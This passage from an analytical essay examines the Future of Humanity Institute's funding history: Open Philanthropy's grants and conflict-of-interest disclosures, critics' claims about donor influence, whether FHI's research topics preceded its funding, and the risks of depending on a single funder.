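Open Philanthropy's public assessment of the 2017 grant names Beckstead as the investigator but does not mention that he used to work at FHI. A disclosure may have accompanied the grant in March 2017 and been removed five months later. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that it used to include such disclosures in its public write-ups, but generally stopped in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones. It thought some of them unnecessarily invaded the privacy of staff and grantees. By the time of the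 2018 award, Open Philanthropy no longer published disclosures by default.

Investigators still had to disclose relevant relationships internally, and whoever approved a grant had to consider those relationships first. Beckstead's colleagues almost certainly knew about his old job anyway. He clearly did not withdraw from investigating either award, but it is not known whether anyone independent checked his work.

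The current rules are stricter, or at least more detailed. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires investigators to list prior employers and close friends that might overlap with their grants. The legal team may then recommend bringing in an independent reviewer or having the investigator step aside. The policy also discourages staff from joining the boards of grantees or potential grantees, and suggests that they attend as observers instead. The summary Open Philanthropy published in 2025 has no section on charity boards, so this advice may be recent. There is no reason to think Beckstead broke any rule that applied in 2020.

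His place on the board may help explain why Open Philanthropy decided in November 2021 to send its $400,000 for FHI's administration through Effective Ventures rather than the Foundation. Paying the Foundation would have meant giving money to a charity whose trustees included the man who had investigated FHI's two main awards. But Effective Ventures was also better equipped to employ people, so his board seat may not have been the reason.

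From 2020 a committee handled the main renewals, rather than Beckstead alone. The decisions then depended less on one person's opinion, though in such a small field other members may also have had friends at FHI.

### The critics

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER in Cambridge argued that the study of existential risk was too close to its donors. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) describes a "techno-utopian approach" that they think dominates the field. It combines the beliefs that people should explore becoming something more than human, that the best future has the largest total of well-being, and that effects on the very distant future often matter most.

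Cremer and Kemp object to the funding partly on democratic grounds. They think few people hold all three beliefs, yet researchers who do were starting to advise governments on risks that affect everyone. Billionaires and millionaires pay for much of this research, and some also sit on advisory boards. Cremer and Kemp believe the approach appeals to important funders, and cite the writings of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, as an example. If researchers and donors share the same uncommon assumptions, neither group is likely to notice when those assumptions are wrong.

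FHI could not easily have replaced Open Philanthropy as a funder, but its grants were a small part of Open Philanthropy's programme. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given about $332 million for work on global catastrophic risks, biosecurity and AI. FHI's eight awards totalled $20.4 million, equal to about 6% of that.

When the paper came out, Cremer wrote that some people, often senior scholars, had tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared it would offend funders such as Open Philanthropy. She said that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, and that she did not know whether the fears about funding were justified. Someone writing for Open Philanthropy replied that whoever had raised these fears did not speak for it, and other grantmakers offered to fund more criticism.

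Researchers may still avoid critical work for fear of losing funding, even though the funders' reassurance is believable. For example, a researcher might need £150,000 for a two-year post and think there is a one in ten chance that a critical paper would lose her the grant. Her expected loss from publishing is £15,000, so she may well write about something else. The funder may never learn that she could have written the paper. If FHI had had many funders, she could have applied elsewhere, but Open Philanthropy made 94% of FHI's known awards by value from 2016 onwards.

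Émile Torres makes stronger accusations in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, a 2021 essay for Current Affairs. Torres attacks longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Torres points out that FHI received large sums from Musk and Jaan Tallinn, and claims that longtermists have little tolerance for dissent. According to Torres, wealthy donors like longtermism because it excuses them from worrying too much about poverty or climate change.

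The ledger supports only part of this. Musk's money was important in 2017, when it made up about a third of FHI's budget, but neither Musk nor Tallinn gave more than about 5% of FHI's known awards. Torres also writes that Beckstead oversaw tens of millions of dollars for FHI, but the 2017 and 2018 awards come to about $14 million, or just under $20 million if the second is counted at its announced maximum.

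Torres goes further in *A Harmful Idea*, arguing that an FHI researcher who agreed with Torres's critique would lose any chance of future funding or jobs at FHI. Torres also accuses FHI of undermining academic freedom by controlling what its people publish, but gives no example of FHI blocking a paper. The cases in the Current Affairs essay are about the wider effective altruism movement, such as colleagues who withdrew from joint work with Torres under pressure.

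*Democratising Risk* is evidence against the strongest form of the accusation. It attacks Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which was central to FHI's work, and Cremer listed FHI as her affiliation when she published it. Her experience also suggests that researchers could suffer for dissenting even if nobody at FHI prohibited it. Torres's claim about control is unproven. Cremer's claim about fear is better supported, because she was describing what colleagues had told her.

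### Did the topics come before the money?

FHI's defenders can reply that it chose its subjects before technology billionaires began funding it, and the dates largely support them. Bostrom published his first paper on existential risk in 2002, three years before FHI existed. FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophes already covered artificial intelligence. In 2009 Bostrom began the book chapter that became *Superintelligence*.

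Anders Sandberg dates FHI's turn towards AI as a main research topic to a conference in January 2011, where participants received an early manuscript of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke there. Stuart Armstrong became a technical AI safety researcher at FHI that year, and Daniel Dewey followed in 2012. FHI held several more conferences on AI before the book came out in 2014. Musk's donation in 2015 and Open Philanthropy's first grant to FHI in 2016 came too late to have caused FHI to take up the subject.

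In this case, FHI seems to have influenced its funders instead. To a fair extent, it helped persuade them that its subjects were worth funding. Musk praised *Superintelligence* before he gave his $10 million, and the book was a large part of Beckstead's case for the 2017 grant. FHI's staff also advised, and later joined, the organisation that became its largest funder.

FHI had one early technology donor, Alexander Tamas, whose superintelligence fellowship it advertised in 2012. This supports the critics' general point that people who made fortunes in technology paid for such work from early on. But by then FHI's members had been discussing the risks of AI for many years, and Bostrom had been working on his book since 2009.

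The dates are less useful for judging the funders' later influence, because a funder can change an institute's mix of research without changing any researcher's views. Suppose an institute has six teams of two people, each with its own subject. If a donor who likes two of the subjects pays for those teams to triple in size, the share of staff working on them rises from a third to 60%, or 12 of 20 people. Nobody has had to drop a project or write something they didn't believe.

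Something like this happened at FHI, most clearly in biosecurity. FHI was interested in the subject before Open Philanthropy became a funder, and took part in a biosecurity workshop at the German Foreign Ministry in September 2014. But Open Philanthropy paid for Piers Millett in 2016 and for a larger team from 2018. AI governance grew similarly, first with FLI's money and then with Open Philanthropy's, until it was FHI's largest group.

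Other subjects stayed small, including whole brain emulation, on which FHI published a roadmap in 2008 and which Sandberg calls a small and somewhat specialised field. That may have had nothing to do with donors, since the necessary technology was far away and FHI deliberately moved on from some topics. To tell how much research FHI gave up for lack of a willing funder, we would need to know which of its proposals were rejected and which applications it never wrote.

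The critics' stronger argument is that donors helped decide which of FHI's ideas gained teams, students and influence. They are wrong if they mean that billionaires gave FHI those ideas. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy* that is hostile to longtermism, calls the usual criticism of the movement's wealthy donors correct but "desperately incomplete". This seems right for FHI, at least in that its ideas need their own assessment, whoever paid for them.

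### The risk of one funder

Open Philanthropy has acknowledged that a field's heavy reliance on it "represents a structural risk", especially in research on global catastrophes. It wrote this in 2024, soon after FHI closed, when Good Ventures decided to stop funding several kinds of work. That work made up less than 5% of Good Ventures' annual giving, but Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees.

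Good Ventures also ruled out funding a possible new field on the moral status of digital minds. FHI had started a programme on this in its last years, under the philosopher Robert Long. In October 2025 Good Ventures reversed its decision on digital minds and became willing to consider some work on macrostrategy. If FHI had survived, the two donors' change of priorities could have left one of its newest programmes without an obvious source of money for over a year.

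Other funders were hard to find. One person who had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, FHI's second-largest source of new awards after 2015, complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged efforts to bring in more donors and refused to support them. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, regretted the lost time and accepted much of the responsibility. FHI did not lose its main funder in these years. Open Philanthropy was still making awards in late 2021, when the Faculty was the obstacle to spending them.

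Looking back, Sandberg concludes that long-term money with fewer restrictions on topic is more valuable than "big funding", because it takes years to build up a subject before other academics consider it worth studying. FHI's record supports this view. The Martin School gave less than a sixth as much as Open Philanthropy, but it paid for researchers over about nine years and for much of the work behind *Superintelligence*. Open Philanthropy's far larger award in 2018 came when FHI was already well known, and FHI could not spend all of it.

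The comparison is a little unfair to Open Philanthropy, whose largest award lasted three years and covered most of FHI's interests. The Faculty's freeze would also have blocked appointments under a smaller, longer grant. But the same sum could have supported FHI for much longer as an endowment. Martin's endowment was expected to pay the School about 5% a year, and at that rate £15.9 million would have produced nearly £800,000 a year, more than FHI's budget in 2014. A donor who gives an endowment can't easily stop paying if the work gets worse, which is a good reason for a foundation to prefer grants. If Oxford had held the endowment, FHI would still have needed the Faculty's approval to spend the income on hiring.
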